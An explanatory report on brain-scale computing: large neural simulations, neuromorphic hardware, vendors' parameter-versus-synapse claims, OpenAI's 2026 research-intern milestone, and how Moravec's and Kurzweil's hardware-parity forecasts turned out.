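Other researchers reached human scale, at least in neuron count, well before exascale computers existed. Izhikevich simulated 100 billion simple neurons on only 27 processors. One second of activity took 50 days to simulate, which is 4.3 million times slower than real time.

In 2012 IBM simulated 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses on the Sequoia supercomputer. The simulation ran 1,542 times slower than real time, so simulating one second of activity took about 26 minutes. The network had six times as many neurons as a human brain but only about 260 synapses per neuron, compared with more than a thousand in a human brain, even at the low estimate of 100 trillion synapses.

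Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on China's LineShine supercomputer, reaching human scale in both. They also describe a 2024 simulation that ran on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs), with the same number of neurons and about half as many synapses.

A team using Fugaku, the Japanese supercomputer, simulated a smaller brain with much more detailed neurons. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, published in November 2025, describes a model of the whole mouse cortex with roughly nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The model divides each neuron into many compartments and tracks the ion flow and voltage in each.

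The table lists these runs alongside a model of part of the macaque cortex, whose developers measured its slowdown. A dash means that neither Feng and colleagues nor the Allen Institute gives a slowdown figure.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 27 processors | 100 billion | recalculated, not stored | 4.3 million |
| IBM, Sequoia | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 1,542 |
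| Human-scale model, 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | – |
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | – |
| Macaque visual areas, 32 GPUs | 4.1 million | 24.2 billion | 15 |
| Human-scale model, LineShine | 86 billion | 100 trillion | – |

A brain simulation's speed in flop/s doesn't show how much compute a real-time simulation would need unless the slowdown is also known. Feng and colleagues' program ran at 24.44 petaflop/s, and its main computation took about 2,900 seconds, but they don't report how many seconds of brain activity this covered. If the simulation was 100 times slower than real time, running it in real time would need 2.4 exaflop/s of the same arithmetic.

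JUPITER is relevant here because of a simulation that its users have planned but not yet run. The macaque model comes from Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*. They estimate that JUPITER, which they still called "upcoming", could hold 20 billion neurons, about as many as the human cortex, and 100 trillion synapses. Their own runs used up to 1,024 GPUs on Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer. At the network size used for their main results, that many GPUs hold about 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses.

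Leonardo's operators didn't allow larger runs, so Golosio and colleagues tested larger networks indirectly. Each GPU builds its own part of the network without communicating with the others, so four GPUs can build their shares of a much larger network even if the rest is never built. This test measures how much memory each share needs and how long it takes to build, but not how fast the whole network would run, because no neurons fire. Futurism's *Computer Brain* nevertheless reported that the team had "demonstrated" that such a network could run on JUPITER.

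### Why an exaflop computer runs so slowly

Feng and colleagues used a part of LineShine with a theoretical top speed of 2.2 exaflop/s, and their simulation reached about 1% of that. The mouse simulation did little better, running at an estimated 7.31 petaflop/s on most of a machine capable of more than 400 petaflop/s.

Most of the delay comes from moving information. When a neuron fires, the computer has to send a message to every part of the program that holds one of that neuron's targets. In the human-scale model, each of the nearly 300,000 parallel processes sends signals to about 19,000 others on average. The average message is 357 bytes long, but the network connections work best with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. Sending these messages one at a time would use about 4% of a connection's capacity.

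Feng and colleagues deal with this by bundling messages that travel in the same direction. This is possible because the simulation reproduces the delays in the brain's signals. A spike that isn't due for another 50 steps can wait for others, or travel early while the processors are busy with something else. The method made the program 59% to 262% faster than one using standard communication software.

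When a spike arrives, the computer has to find the affected synapses, which takes many separate memory reads and very little arithmetic. The researchers also improved this step by dividing the neurons among processor threads so that no two threads try to update the same neuron at once. The human-scale model needs the memory of at least 4,608 of LineShine's 22,680 nodes to run.

Mohr was therefore right to worry about memory. A machine's TOP500 score is a poor guide to how fast it can simulate a brain, so a programme that aimed only to build an exaflop computer could meet its target and still disappoint the neuroscientists who use the machine. Changing the software can help as much as buying a faster computer.

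### What a neuron count leaves out

A brain-sized simulation needs a map of which neurons connect to which. No such map exists for the human brain, so Feng and colleagues used MRI scans, which show how strongly different regions connect. They divided the cortex into 18,432 blocks and spread 16 billion neurons among them, or almost 900,000 per block on average. They divided the rest of the brain, with 70 billion neurons, into only 1,536 blocks, or about 46 million neurons per block. The scans guide the connections between blocks, but the program assigns individual connections at random, following general rules about how cells of different types connect.

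Even a complete map of a nervous system may not be enough to simulate it, as the roundworm *C. elegans* shows. The human-scale model has far more neurons than the worm and is based on far less information about each one.

**Detail within the cells** is also missing from the model on LineShine, which treats a neuron as a unit that adds up its inputs, slowly loses the total and fires when the total gets high enough. The mouse model is far more realistic, but it has only nine million neurons. Simulating the 16 billion neurons of the human cortex in the same detail and at the same speed would take about 1,800 computers like Fugaku, if the work grows in proportion to the number of neurons. Nobody yet knows whether the extra detail affects what a brain can do.

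The simulation by Feng and colleagues doesn't include learning. They kept the strength of every synapse fixed because, they say, biologists don't yet know enough about how synapses change to model those changes reliably across a whole brain. This part of Hinton's criticism still applies twelve years later.

Fixed synapses also reduce the memory a simulation needs. Like Izhikevich before them, Feng and colleagues can regenerate synapses when a spike arrives instead of storing them. Their program derives each synapse from a formula that produces the same apparently random numbers every time. In a test on part of the simulated brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8% of the original. If the synapses changed with experience, the formula would no longer give their current strengths, and the computer would have to store the changes.

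Finally, the simulations omit **behaviour**. The human-scale, mouse and macaque simulations all represent a brain at rest, and the macaque model reproduces the activity of lightly anaesthetised animals. None is required to recognise an object or solve a problem. Feng and colleagues compare firing patterns in healthy and epileptic versions of their model, and find more irregular, clustered activity in the epileptic one. They acknowledge that the output of such simulations doesn't yet match the signals that brain scanners record.

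The teams want to study how epilepsy and other diseases affect the brain, and a model can be useful for that without thinking. But matching the brain's neuron count provides almost no evidence about whether a computer can match the brain's abilities.

Public announcements often leave out that difference. WAM's *China unveils top 10 applications of homegrown AI supercluster* (21 October 2026) reported that a new Chinese computer, Dawning 8000, had helped create the "world's first digital twin of the human brain" with about 100 billion neurons. Izhikevich had already simulated that many neurons on 27 processors. The term "digital twin" also suggests a copy of an actual brain, and nobody has the wiring data to make one.

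### Neuromorphic computers and the 20-watt target

Some engineers try to reduce data movement by designing hardware that works more like the brain. These neuromorphic computers usually place memory close to the processors and communicate through spikes. Neuromorphic computing was one of the Human Brain Project's main activities, and EBRAINS still maintains software for the neuromorphic computer SpiNNaker. Its successor, SpiNNaker 2, is described by its designers as a system of ten million processor cores for both brain simulation and machine learning.

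Developers of these machines often count synaptic operations instead of FLOP. One synaptic operation delivers one spike through one synapse. The unit suits hardware built to deliver spikes, but it changes the brain figure. Carlsmith's estimate of 10^13 to 10^15 spike arrivals a second puts the brain at 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic operations a second, which is numerically 1,000 to 100,000 times lower than an exaflop (10^18 FLOP a second).

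A neuromorphic computer and an exaflop machine could therefore each match the brain by a different measure, although their speeds differed by a factor of thousands. Both claims might be consistent with the same biology, because the first measure counts the spikes that arrive and the second estimates the arithmetic a conventional computer needs to reproduce their effects. Neither measure shows what the machine can do with the spikes or the arithmetic.

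The brain's power consumption, about 20 watts, is another kind of target. Researchers can estimate it from the oxygen and sugar the brain uses, without deciding how many FLOP to assign to each synapse. They can also measure a computer's power use directly. A target in watts therefore avoids most of the uncertainty in a target in FLOP/s.

The 20 megawatts in the American exascale plans is a separate figure, a limit on how much electricity a very large computer could use. At one exaflop, it works out at 50 billion operations per joule. Of the five exascale machines on the November 2026 TOP500 list, only JUPITER uses less than 20 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware. It uses 15.79 megawatts, while LineShine uses 42.22. Most of the others are faster than one exaflop, so all except Aurora manage at least 50 billion operations per joule. Engineers have largely met that efficiency goal, though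 years late.

A 20-watt target means little unless it specifies a task, because many laptops run on 20 watts. An engineer has to say what the computer should do with that power, such as simulate a particular network in real time or recognise objects as accurately as a person. Neuromorphic researchers share one such test, which is to simulate a model of a small piece of cortex with its natural density of neurons and synapses. *Constructive community race* (2025) credits that model with driving progress in the field.

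Engineers who choose a specific task don't need a figure for the brain, because they can compare the energy that different machines use to complete it. But energy efficiency mainly affects how much a system costs to run and where people can use it. A computer that did everything a person can do on 20 megawatts would still be a human-level AI, even though it would miss the brain's energy target by a factor of a million.

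## How have AI companies and chip makers used brain-sized targets?

AI companies and chip makers have mostly measured the brain by counting its synapses and comparing that count with the number of parameters in an AI model, which are the numbers that training adjusts. When the chip maker Cerebras (2021) announced "the world's first brain-scale AI solution", it said the brain has about 100 trillion synapses and described parameters as "synapse equivalents", so a model with 100 trillion parameters would count as brain-sized. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2021), used 125 trillion synapses in a keynote the same year, though he called the comparison "very loose".

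### One parameter for one synapse

Comparing parameters to synapses has some basis. Each unit in an artificial neural network multiplies the signals it receives by its parameters and adds up the results. A parameter therefore sets how strongly one unit influences another, much as a synapse's strength does in the simplest models of the brain.

A synapse may do more than a parameter. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations for each spike that arrives at a synapse, whereas using a parameter takes two, a multiplication and an addition. Synapses also keep changing as a person learns, while developers normally fix a model's parameters before releasing it. On the other hand, Cerebras wrote in its announcement that artificial networks are "over-parametrized", meaning they have more parameters than they need. Nobody knows how many parameters are equivalent to one synapse, and the number could be more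 or less than one.

Parameters and synapses also differ in how often they are active. A dense language model uses every parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) it processes, so at ten tokens a second it uses each parameter ten times a second. Carlsmith estimates that the average synapse receives a spike only once every one to ten seconds.

Sparse models can grow larger without using more computation per token. In the most common kind, called mixture-of-experts, developers divide much of the network into "experts". The Decoder explains that the model activates only the part of the network it needs for each token. The table compares OpenAI's GPT-3, a dense model from 2020, with two hypothetical brain-sized models. The sparse one activates 1% of its parameters at a time.

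| Model | Parameters stored | Parameters used per token | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 3.5 × 10^11 |
| Dense, brain-sized | 100 trillion | 100 trillion | 2 × 10^14 |
| Sparse, brain-sized | 100 trillion | 1 trillion | 2 × 10^12 |

The sparse model has 570 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses only about six times as much computation per token. Doubling the parameter count by adding experts would mainly require more memory and would hardly change the computation per token.

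A parameter count is closer to a measure of storage than of speed, and people confuse the two. CDOTrends' *Nvidia Wants To Democratize AI With Trillion-Parameter Computer Intelligence* quotes the analyst Karl Freund, who compared a planned trillion-parameter system with the brain's roughly 150 trillion connections. He concluded that it would be "only 100 times slower than the human brain", but having a hundredth of the connections doesn't make a system a hundred times slower.

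### OpenAI's hypothesis and Nvidia's forecast

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chairman, said at the time that the company was testing an old hypothesis that developers could create artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people and eventually surpass them, by training a neural network "close to the size of the human brain". OpenAI thought it was "five orders of magnitude" away from a network that big, according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft invests $1bn in effort to replicate human brain*.

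A 100,000-fold increase fits the synapse comparison. GPT-2, which OpenAI had announced in February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, and 100,000 times as many would be 150 trillion. The newspaper took Brockman to mean a computer 100,000 times as powerful as those of 2019. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had found the computation used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.5 months. At that pace, a 100,000-fold increase takes just under five years, so OpenAI could have expected to reach it around spring 2024.

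However, a 100,000-fold increase in computation would be enough only if OpenAI trained the giant network on the same amount of data as the small one. If the data grew in step with the network, the computation would have to increase 10-billion-fold. OpenAI did not publish the size of GPT-4, its main model of 2023, so outsiders can't tell how close it came.

In April 2021, Nvidia's Jensen Huang predicted that language models would pass the same milestone, 100 trillion parameters, by 2023. He said they had grown from 65 million parameters to 175 billion in three years and that their size was doubling every two and a half months. At that rate, a model the size of GPT-3 would reach 100 trillion parameters in 23 months, which fits his forecast. But the models whose sizes developers published in 2023 were far smaller.

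Huang's forecast extended a real trend, but he also had a commercial interest in it. He said that training a trillion-parameter model would take three to four months on Selene, Nvidia's own supercomputer, and that the world would therefore need lots of the company's SuperPODs, which cost $7 million to $60 million each.

### Machines for models that nobody had trained

Cerebras, which makes each of its chips from an entire silicon wafer, tried to remove the memory limit. Its CS-2 computer keeps a model's parameters in a separate store and streams them to the chip layer by layer, so the maximum model size depends on the store's capacity. Cerebras planned to offer stores of up to 2.4 petabytes and claimed that one CS-2 could then support a model with 120 trillion parameters.

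Cerebras's claim was about the system's capacity. Its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, told Wired in *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible* (2021) that the company had tested the system with "synthetic parameters". It hadn't trained a model of that size because none existed, and it hadn't published benchmark results.

Customers later used the hardware for much smaller models. In a later statement that TechPowerUp reposted, Cerebras advertised training models of 1.3 to 20 billion parameters on a single CS-2. The brain-scale model has 6,000 times as many parameters as the largest of these. Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory had said in the 2021 announcement that, for language models, "insights scale directly with parameters". When Argonne added a Cerebras cluster with the new memory system, its computing facility, ALCF, said the cluster was meant for language models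 with billions of parameters.

Feldman also told Wired that, from talking to OpenAI, he understood GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters and wouldn't be ready for several years. Others repeated the number much more confidently than he had. A writer who helped spread the story admits in The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4* that he turned Feldman's "about 100 trillion" into a firm statement and played down "several years". Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the rumour "complete bullshit" in January 2023, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors*.

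The British chip maker Graphcore set a bigger target. In *Graphcore announces roadmap to Ultra Intelligence AI Supercomputer*, its founders, Toon and Knowles (2022), promised a machine by 2024 that would "surpass the parametric capacity of the brain". They named it the Good computer, after Jack Good, who wrote about an "ultra-intelligent machine" in 1965. It would run at over 10 exaflops in the arithmetic used for AI, support models with 500 trillion parameters and cost about $120 million.

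Knowles told AIwire (2022) that Graphcore didn't know what surpassing the brain would take but could make some guesses. The brain has hundreds of trillions of synaptic weights, and the largest models at the time had about a trillion parameters, so he estimated that AI had another two or three orders of magnitude to go.

The Good computer might not have had enough memory to train a model with 500 trillion parameters. Graphcore planned up to 4 petabytes, or 8 bytes for each parameter. Cerebras allowed 20 bytes per parameter, probably because training requires storing other numbers alongside each one. At 20 bytes each, the Good computer would have had room for 200 trillion parameters. Graphcore may have had in mind a more compact format or a model that was already trained.

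Graphcore had not delivered the computer when the Japanese investor SoftBank bought the company in July 2024. Sources told Jon Peddie Research (2024) that the computer was "far from ready". The problems were probably as much commercial as technical, since Graphcore had lost $205 million before tax in 2022 on sales of $2.7 million, according to Morningstar. Turing Post (2026) blames the dominance of Nvidia's software and the collapse of major deals, among other things. Graphcore still exists as part of SoftBank.

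Some vendors defined brain scale by speed instead of parameter count. In January 2022, Danilak (2022) wrote in *What's next?* that a consortium would use technology from his company, Tachyum, to build a "human brain-scale AI supercomputer" by the end of that year. It would run at 64 exaflops, or 64 billion billion AI operations a second. He didn't show how he derived that speed from the brain, and it is 64 times the popular estimate of one exaflop for the brain. Across these products, "brain-scale" could mean 120 trillion parameters, 500 trillion parameters or 64 exaflops.

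### BaGuaLu's 174 trillion parameters

Chinese researchers came closest to running a brain-sized model. Their system, BaGuaLu, trains mixture-of-experts models on over 37 million processor cores of the latest Sunway supercomputer. *BAGUALU* (Ma, He and Qiu, 2022) reports that the system can train a model with 14.5 trillion parameters at over one exaflop in mixed precision. The paper also says the system "has the capability to train" a model with 174 trillion parameters, which it compares to the number of synapses in a human brain.

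Being able to train a model doesn't mean the trained model will work well. The researchers also trained a model with 1.93 trillion parameters and found that it outperformed Google's Switch Transformer, another sparse model. That is evidence of quality, but for a model only about 1% of the size that made the news. At the larger sizes, the engineering achievement was fitting the parameters into the machine's memory and keeping millions of cores busy.

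The South China Morning Post reported that the supercomputer had run a model "as sophisticated as a human brain". The paper's abstract compares only the model's parameter count with the brain's synapse count, not their sophistication. Because the model is sparse, its parameter count also overstates how much of the network processes any one token.

### Why developers stopped chasing parameter counts

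In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. DeepMind's Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as the company's earlier model Gopher. The researchers trained it on more than four times as much text, using about the same amount of computation, and it did better on most tests. They recommended increasing model size and data in equal proportion, which works out to about 20 tokens per parameter.

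This finding suggests that a dense brain-sized model would be a very poor use of computing power. With 100 trillion parameters, it would need 2,000 trillion tokens of text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, three times as many as using the model, so the total comes to 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP. The Good computer, running continuously at 10 exaflops, would have needed nearly 4,000 years. A sparse model would need much less computation because it uses only some of its parameters for each token, but this also makes its parameter count less meaningful.

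The Decoder's *GPT-4 only launches when it is safe and responsible to do so* cited Chinchilla as a reason to doubt the 100-trillion-parameter rumour. In April 2023 Altman said at MIT that the era of "giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways. Meyer (2023) reports that Altman wanted to focus on rapidly increasing capability instead. Altman compared the interest in parameters to chip makers' race for higher clock speeds in the 1990s and 2000s. The Decoder notes that he considers clock speed almost irrelevant for today's phones.

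Some observers suspected that OpenAI couldn't get enough chips. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, disagreed and told VentureBeat that developers "may have made models larger than necessary". Both explanations could be true, since a shortage of chips gives developers more reason to avoid wasting them on an oversized model. Altman thought parameter counts might well keep rising, but he objected to treating them as a measure of quality.

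Developers then found other ways to improve a model without making it bigger. One is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to successful answers. Another is to use more computation when someone runs the model. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, combines the two, since OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to work through a problem at length before answering. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of working does about 100 times as many operations as it would if it answered in 100 tokens. Its parameters are the same in both cases, so comparing them with the brain's synapses doesn't reflect the difference.

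### The milestones of 2026

Companies now announce how much electricity their data centres will use, how much they will spend on them, and what work their AI systems can do. Power and spending are easier to check than a brain-equivalent compute estimate, but they are still inputs, so a company could meet both targets and have a disappointing model.

In October 2025 OpenAI set itself two milestones based on the research tasks its AI could do, which The Information attributes to the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI wanted AI that could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first milestone "according to our measurements". It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human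 direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

To meet this milestone, a system has to keep working towards a goal through many steps, which takes more than fast hardware or a large memory. Cerebras could demonstrate its brain-scale capacity with made-up parameters, but a system with made-up parameters could not do an intern's work.

OpenAI's evidence supports a narrower claim than "intern" might suggest. The company had an AI agent judge whether other agents succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them, and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. People still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and the definition involves longer tasks, of a few days. Agents did very little high-level planning.

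By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out that this measures how much work the company hands to agents and doesn't mean that each researcher's agents replace three colleagues. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, but OpenAI notes that they had much more computing power.

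The main weakness is that OpenAI chose the target, collected the data and decided it had succeeded. News reports such as Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) pass on the company's announcement and are not independent tests. The definition includes no minimum success rate or limit on how much help the system may receive, so an outsider with all of OpenAI's data could still reach a different conclusion.

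The March 2028 target is even vaguer. OpenAI describes an "automated AI researcher" that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), but doesn't specify how long a task it should be able to complete or how often it should succeed. OpenAI also says that governments should require AI companies to publicly track their progress towards automated research. Such a rule would make the companies' claims easier to compare if it also set common definitions.

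## How did forecasts based on hardware parity turn out?

Computers reached most of the speeds and prices that the roboticist Hans Moravec forecast in 1988 and 1998, usually early. In 1999, the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil used a much higher estimate of the brain's computing power and expected a cheap computer to match it around 2020, which didn't happen. None of the machines that reached parity could think like a person, but both men expected human-level AI to come later than the hardware, and the dates they gave for it are still in the future.

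### From a brain figure to a date

To forecast by hardware parity, a forecaster starts with an estimate of the brain's computing power, extends the trend in how much computing a dollar buys, and finds the year when a machine of a given price will match the estimate. Nick Bostrom described this method in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, when the fastest supercomputer ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. He claimed only that it shows when computers will have enough "raw power" to match a human intellect.

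*Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), a debate between Moravec, the economist Robin Hanson and other readers, includes an example from Moravec. In it, a researcher's computer starts at 100 MIPS (million instructions per second), human performance takes 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second, and the price of computing halves every year. For the same money, the computer has to become a million times faster, which takes about twenty doublings, so parity arrives around year 20, or about 2018 if year 1 is 1998.

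Forecast dates for hardware parity depend heavily on the stated price of the hardware. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected supercomputers to have more than enough power within a decade. But he expected their owners to keep them for physics and mathematics, because hiring a person would be far cheaper than tying up a machine that cost tens of millions of dollars. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

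Prices other than $1,000 are just as defensible. Katja Grace (2015) of AI Impacts wrote that forecasters need to know, among other things, how much anyone is likely to pay. If computing gets ten times cheaper every four years, raising the acceptable price from $1,000 to $1 million makes parity arrive twelve years earlier.

An error in the estimate of the brain's computing power often shifts a parity forecast less than an error in how fast computing prices fall. Anders Sandberg, who commented on Moravec's paper, counted signals between groups of neurons and got a figure a hundred times higher than Moravec's. If prices halve every year, a hundredfold error delays parity by less than seven years. If prices halved every two years instead, parity in Moravec's example would come twenty years later.

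### Why would the software follow?

These steps predict when the hardware will be available. To forecast AI, the forecaster must also assume that people will soon write or train programs that use the hardware well once it is cheap. Dan Clemmensen, an engineer who joined the same debate, estimated that less than $6,000 of programmable chips could give a desktop computer the power of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that had just beaten the world chess champion. He concluded that the hardware for human-level AI already existed and that the rest was "merely" a matter of programming.

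In his 1998 paper, Moravec defended the assumption by arguing that AI had made little progress because its programs kept running at about 1 MIPS between 1960 and 1990. The power of computers in general grew 100,000-fold over that period, he wrote, but AI researchers could afford only smaller and cheaper machines. Good programs for reading printed text appeared once widely available computers reached 10 MIPS, and programs that could learn unusual typefaces from examples appeared after 100 MIPS.

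He had made the case in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978) by comparing AI with flight. Building an aircraft with a weak engine is very difficult, but with enough power even a shingle will fly, and engineers can then improve the design. In the same way, researchers with fast computers could try crude methods and learn from the results, instead of searching for clever shortcuts that might not exist.

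Hanson asked whose computer was supposed to determine progress. If it was the typical researcher's, the field could speed up by dismissing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. He also questioned Moravec's examples of chess, speech and image analysis, because many AI researchers had avoided those fields, thinking they needed too much computing power. Those researchers preferred problems where they thought programs mainly lacked knowledge, which faster hardware might not supply.

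Moravec replied by extending his example. With 1,000 researchers, AI arrives in year 20. If their employer dismisses half of them and spends the savings on doubling the others' computing power, it arrives in year 19. Ten researchers with a supercomputer each could have it in year 14, but only if they make every discovery the thousand would have made. Moravec doubted they could, because AI takes so much trial and error. Hanson answered that the model needed to include how many trials AI would take and what each would cost. He pointed out that if adding workers never made them less productive, the best plan would be to stop research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

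Hanson found the main gap in the forecast. Moravec calculated how long the hardware would take, but he assumed that a thousand researchers would finish the software in the same twenty years. He admitted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers, but under the conditions of the time he considered computer power "the pacing factor for AI".

Moravec's evidence from chess was weaker than it looked, because it depended on an efficiency he gave no measurement of. Deep Blue's specialised chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He found it plausible that the champion, Garry Kasparov, could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and took the close match as support for his estimate. If the efficiency was only one in 3,000, the same match would imply a brain figure of about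 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times higher.

Kurzweil expected the software to come largely from neuroscience. He thought better scanners would show researchers how each region of the brain processes information, so they could copy its methods. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, a few years after personal computers became fast enough to run them. Developers instead built today's language models by training them on huge amounts of text.

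Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, concluded from Kurzweil's 1999 book that computing power and data would both keep growing exponentially. Learning methods that could exploit them would therefore become more and more valuable, giving people a strong incentive to find them. In 2011 he gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, and he repeated that estimate in 2023. His argument depends on growth in computing but hardly at all on an estimate of the brain's computing power, so it would still hold if Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates were both wrong.

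### What did Moravec predict in "Mind Children"?

Critics often say that Moravec's 1988 book, *Mind Children*, predicted human-level AI by 2010. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who rejects brain-based forecasts in general, wrote a dialogue in which a fictional Moravec predicts it will arrive around 2010.

Finney (1999), in *Re: Hans Moravec*, a message to a mailing list, quoted Moravec's forecast of when computer hardware would be powerful enough for human-level AI. Moravec expected $10 million supercomputers to reach that level before 2010 and $1,000 personal computers to reach it by 2030. The forecast in his book assumes that hardware will keep improving at the existing rate and that human-level AI requires 10^13 operations a second.

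Moravec gave a separate date for intelligent machines. In the book's opening, quoted by Kirkus Reviews in 1988, he wrote, "I believe that robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years," which means by 2038.

Moravec caused some of the confusion himself. A heading in the book predicts human equivalence in 40 years, which some readers take to mean intelligence and others computing power. One reader, ^z, in *MindChildren*, took the book's central thesis to be humanlike intelligence by 2030 and complained in 2003 that fundamental progress in software was missing. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (Moravec, 1998), Moravec summarised the forecast as "humanlike performance" on $10,000 personal computers in forty years. But in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he described it purely in terms of speed, as 10 trillion operations a second in a $10,000 computer by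 about 2020 or 2030.

The two prices, $1,000 and $10,000, fit the same trend. Moravec wrote in *The Universal Robot* (1991) that machine calculation had improved a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, prices fall tenfold in about seven years, so a computer that costs $1,000 in 2030 would cost $10,000 in about 2023.

The book contains a hardware forecast for 2010, another for about 2030, and an AI forecast for 2038. The 2010 date is a forecast of AI only if one assumes that the software arrives with the first adequate supercomputer, and Moravec did not expect people to use such expensive machines for AI.

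Confusing Moravec's hardware dates with his dates for human-level machines also makes him look less consistent than he was. Finney joked that Moravec had postponed AI by at least ten years, because by 1999 he was predicting human-level machines by 2040. But Finney was comparing 2040 with the old hardware dates. The opening sentence of *Mind Children* implied 2038, only two years earlier. In 1991 Moravec expected robots that reason like people between 2030 and 2040, and according to Elon University's record of old predictions, he gave *Wired* the date 2040 in 1995. In *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that robot brains would start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

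Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power changed much more than his AI dates did. It rose from 10^12 operations a second in the 1970s to 10^13 in 1988 and 10^14 in 1998. The last increase hardly affected his date for cheap brain-equivalent hardware because, he explained, computing costs had also started to fall faster.

### How the forecasts compare with the machines

The table shows when a machine of the stated price reached each estimate of the brain's computing power. The years for personal computers are based on the launch prices of Nvidia graphics cards, which do many calculations at once and suit neural networks well.

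| Brain figure and price | Year forecast | Year reached | What AI could do that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1970s: 10^12, a few billion dollars | within about ten years, given a crash programme | by 1997, for tens of millions | beat the world chess champion; take dictation |
| Moravec, 1988: 10^13, $10 million | before 2010 | by 2004, for about $6 million | steer experimental robots over long distances |
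| Moravec, 1988: 10^13, $1,000 | by 2030 | about 2017 | beat the best Go players; sort photographs |
| Moravec, 1998: 10^14, $1,000 | 2020s | about 2020 in 16-bit arithmetic | write fluent text, with frequent errors of reasoning |
| Kurzweil, 1999: 2 × 10^16, about $1,000 | around 2020 | not by 2025 | – |
| Grace, 2015: 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS, $100 an hour | 2022 to 2029 | probably not by 2025 | – |

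Moravec's earliest forecast was that a project on the scale of the Apollo Moon landings could connect a million of the new microprocessors within about ten years. Nobody started such a project, so the forecast was never properly tested.

Moravec's 1988 supercomputer forecast did well. According to Moravec, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured their combined speed at over 10 trillion operations a second. That was at least five years earlier than he had forecast, and the price was well below his estimate.

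The personal computer forecasts also look good, though they are harder to judge. Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti card went on sale in 2017 for $699, with a peak speed of about 11 trillion 32-bit operations a second. The rest of the computer costs extra, but prices had roughly doubled since 1988, so a complete machine could still cost less than $1,000 in 1988 money. The V100 chip, which Carlsmith priced at about $10,000 in 2020 for 10^14 FLOP/s, also beats the version of the forecast that Moravec remembered, because it is ten times as fast as that version required.

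How Moravec's 1998 forecast turned out depends on the precision of the arithmetic. The RTX 3080, released in 2020 at $699, passes 10^14 operations a second only in 16-bit arithmetic, and many buyers paid more because of shortages. The RTX 5090 reaches the same speed in 32-bit arithmetic, but it came out in 2025 at $1,999, about $1,000 in 1998 dollars, not including the rest of the computer. Both years fall within the 2020s, the decade Moravec forecast.

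Moravec's success depends partly on graphics cards, a kind of chip he did not have in mind. He measured computers in general-purpose instructions, and an ordinary desktop processor with sixteen cores still executes fewer than 10^12 of those a second. Without graphics cards, a home computer therefore falls short of even his 1988 figure. Excluding them seems too strict, though, because he derived his figures from robot vision, which graphics cards handle well.

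Kurzweil's forecast was wrong about price. In 32-bit arithmetic, the RTX 5090 reaches about a two-hundredth of his brain estimate of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. Even its advertised peak in 4-bit arithmetic, about 3.4 × 10^15, is only a sixth of that estimate. In 2005 he halved the estimate to 10^16 but still expected personal computers to reach it by around 2020, which they also failed to do.

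Kurzweil's brain estimate gives a fairly good forecast for hardware that costs about as much per hour as a well-paid employee, though a poor one for a household computer. Grace (2015) calculated in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* that hardware matching the estimate would cost $100 an hour in about four years, or 2019. At Carlsmith's prices, 200 V100 chips would supply 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s for $2 million. Over three years of continuous use, that comes to about $76 an hour, excluding electricity and the rest of the machine.

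Grace's own forecast used TEPS, the benchmark for communication. She estimated that matching the brain's communication would cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour in 2015. To reach $100 an hour, the price had to fall by a factor of 47 to 1,700. She assumed a tenfold fall every four years, which she called a "fairly wild guess", and estimated that reaching $100 an hour would take seven to fourteen years.

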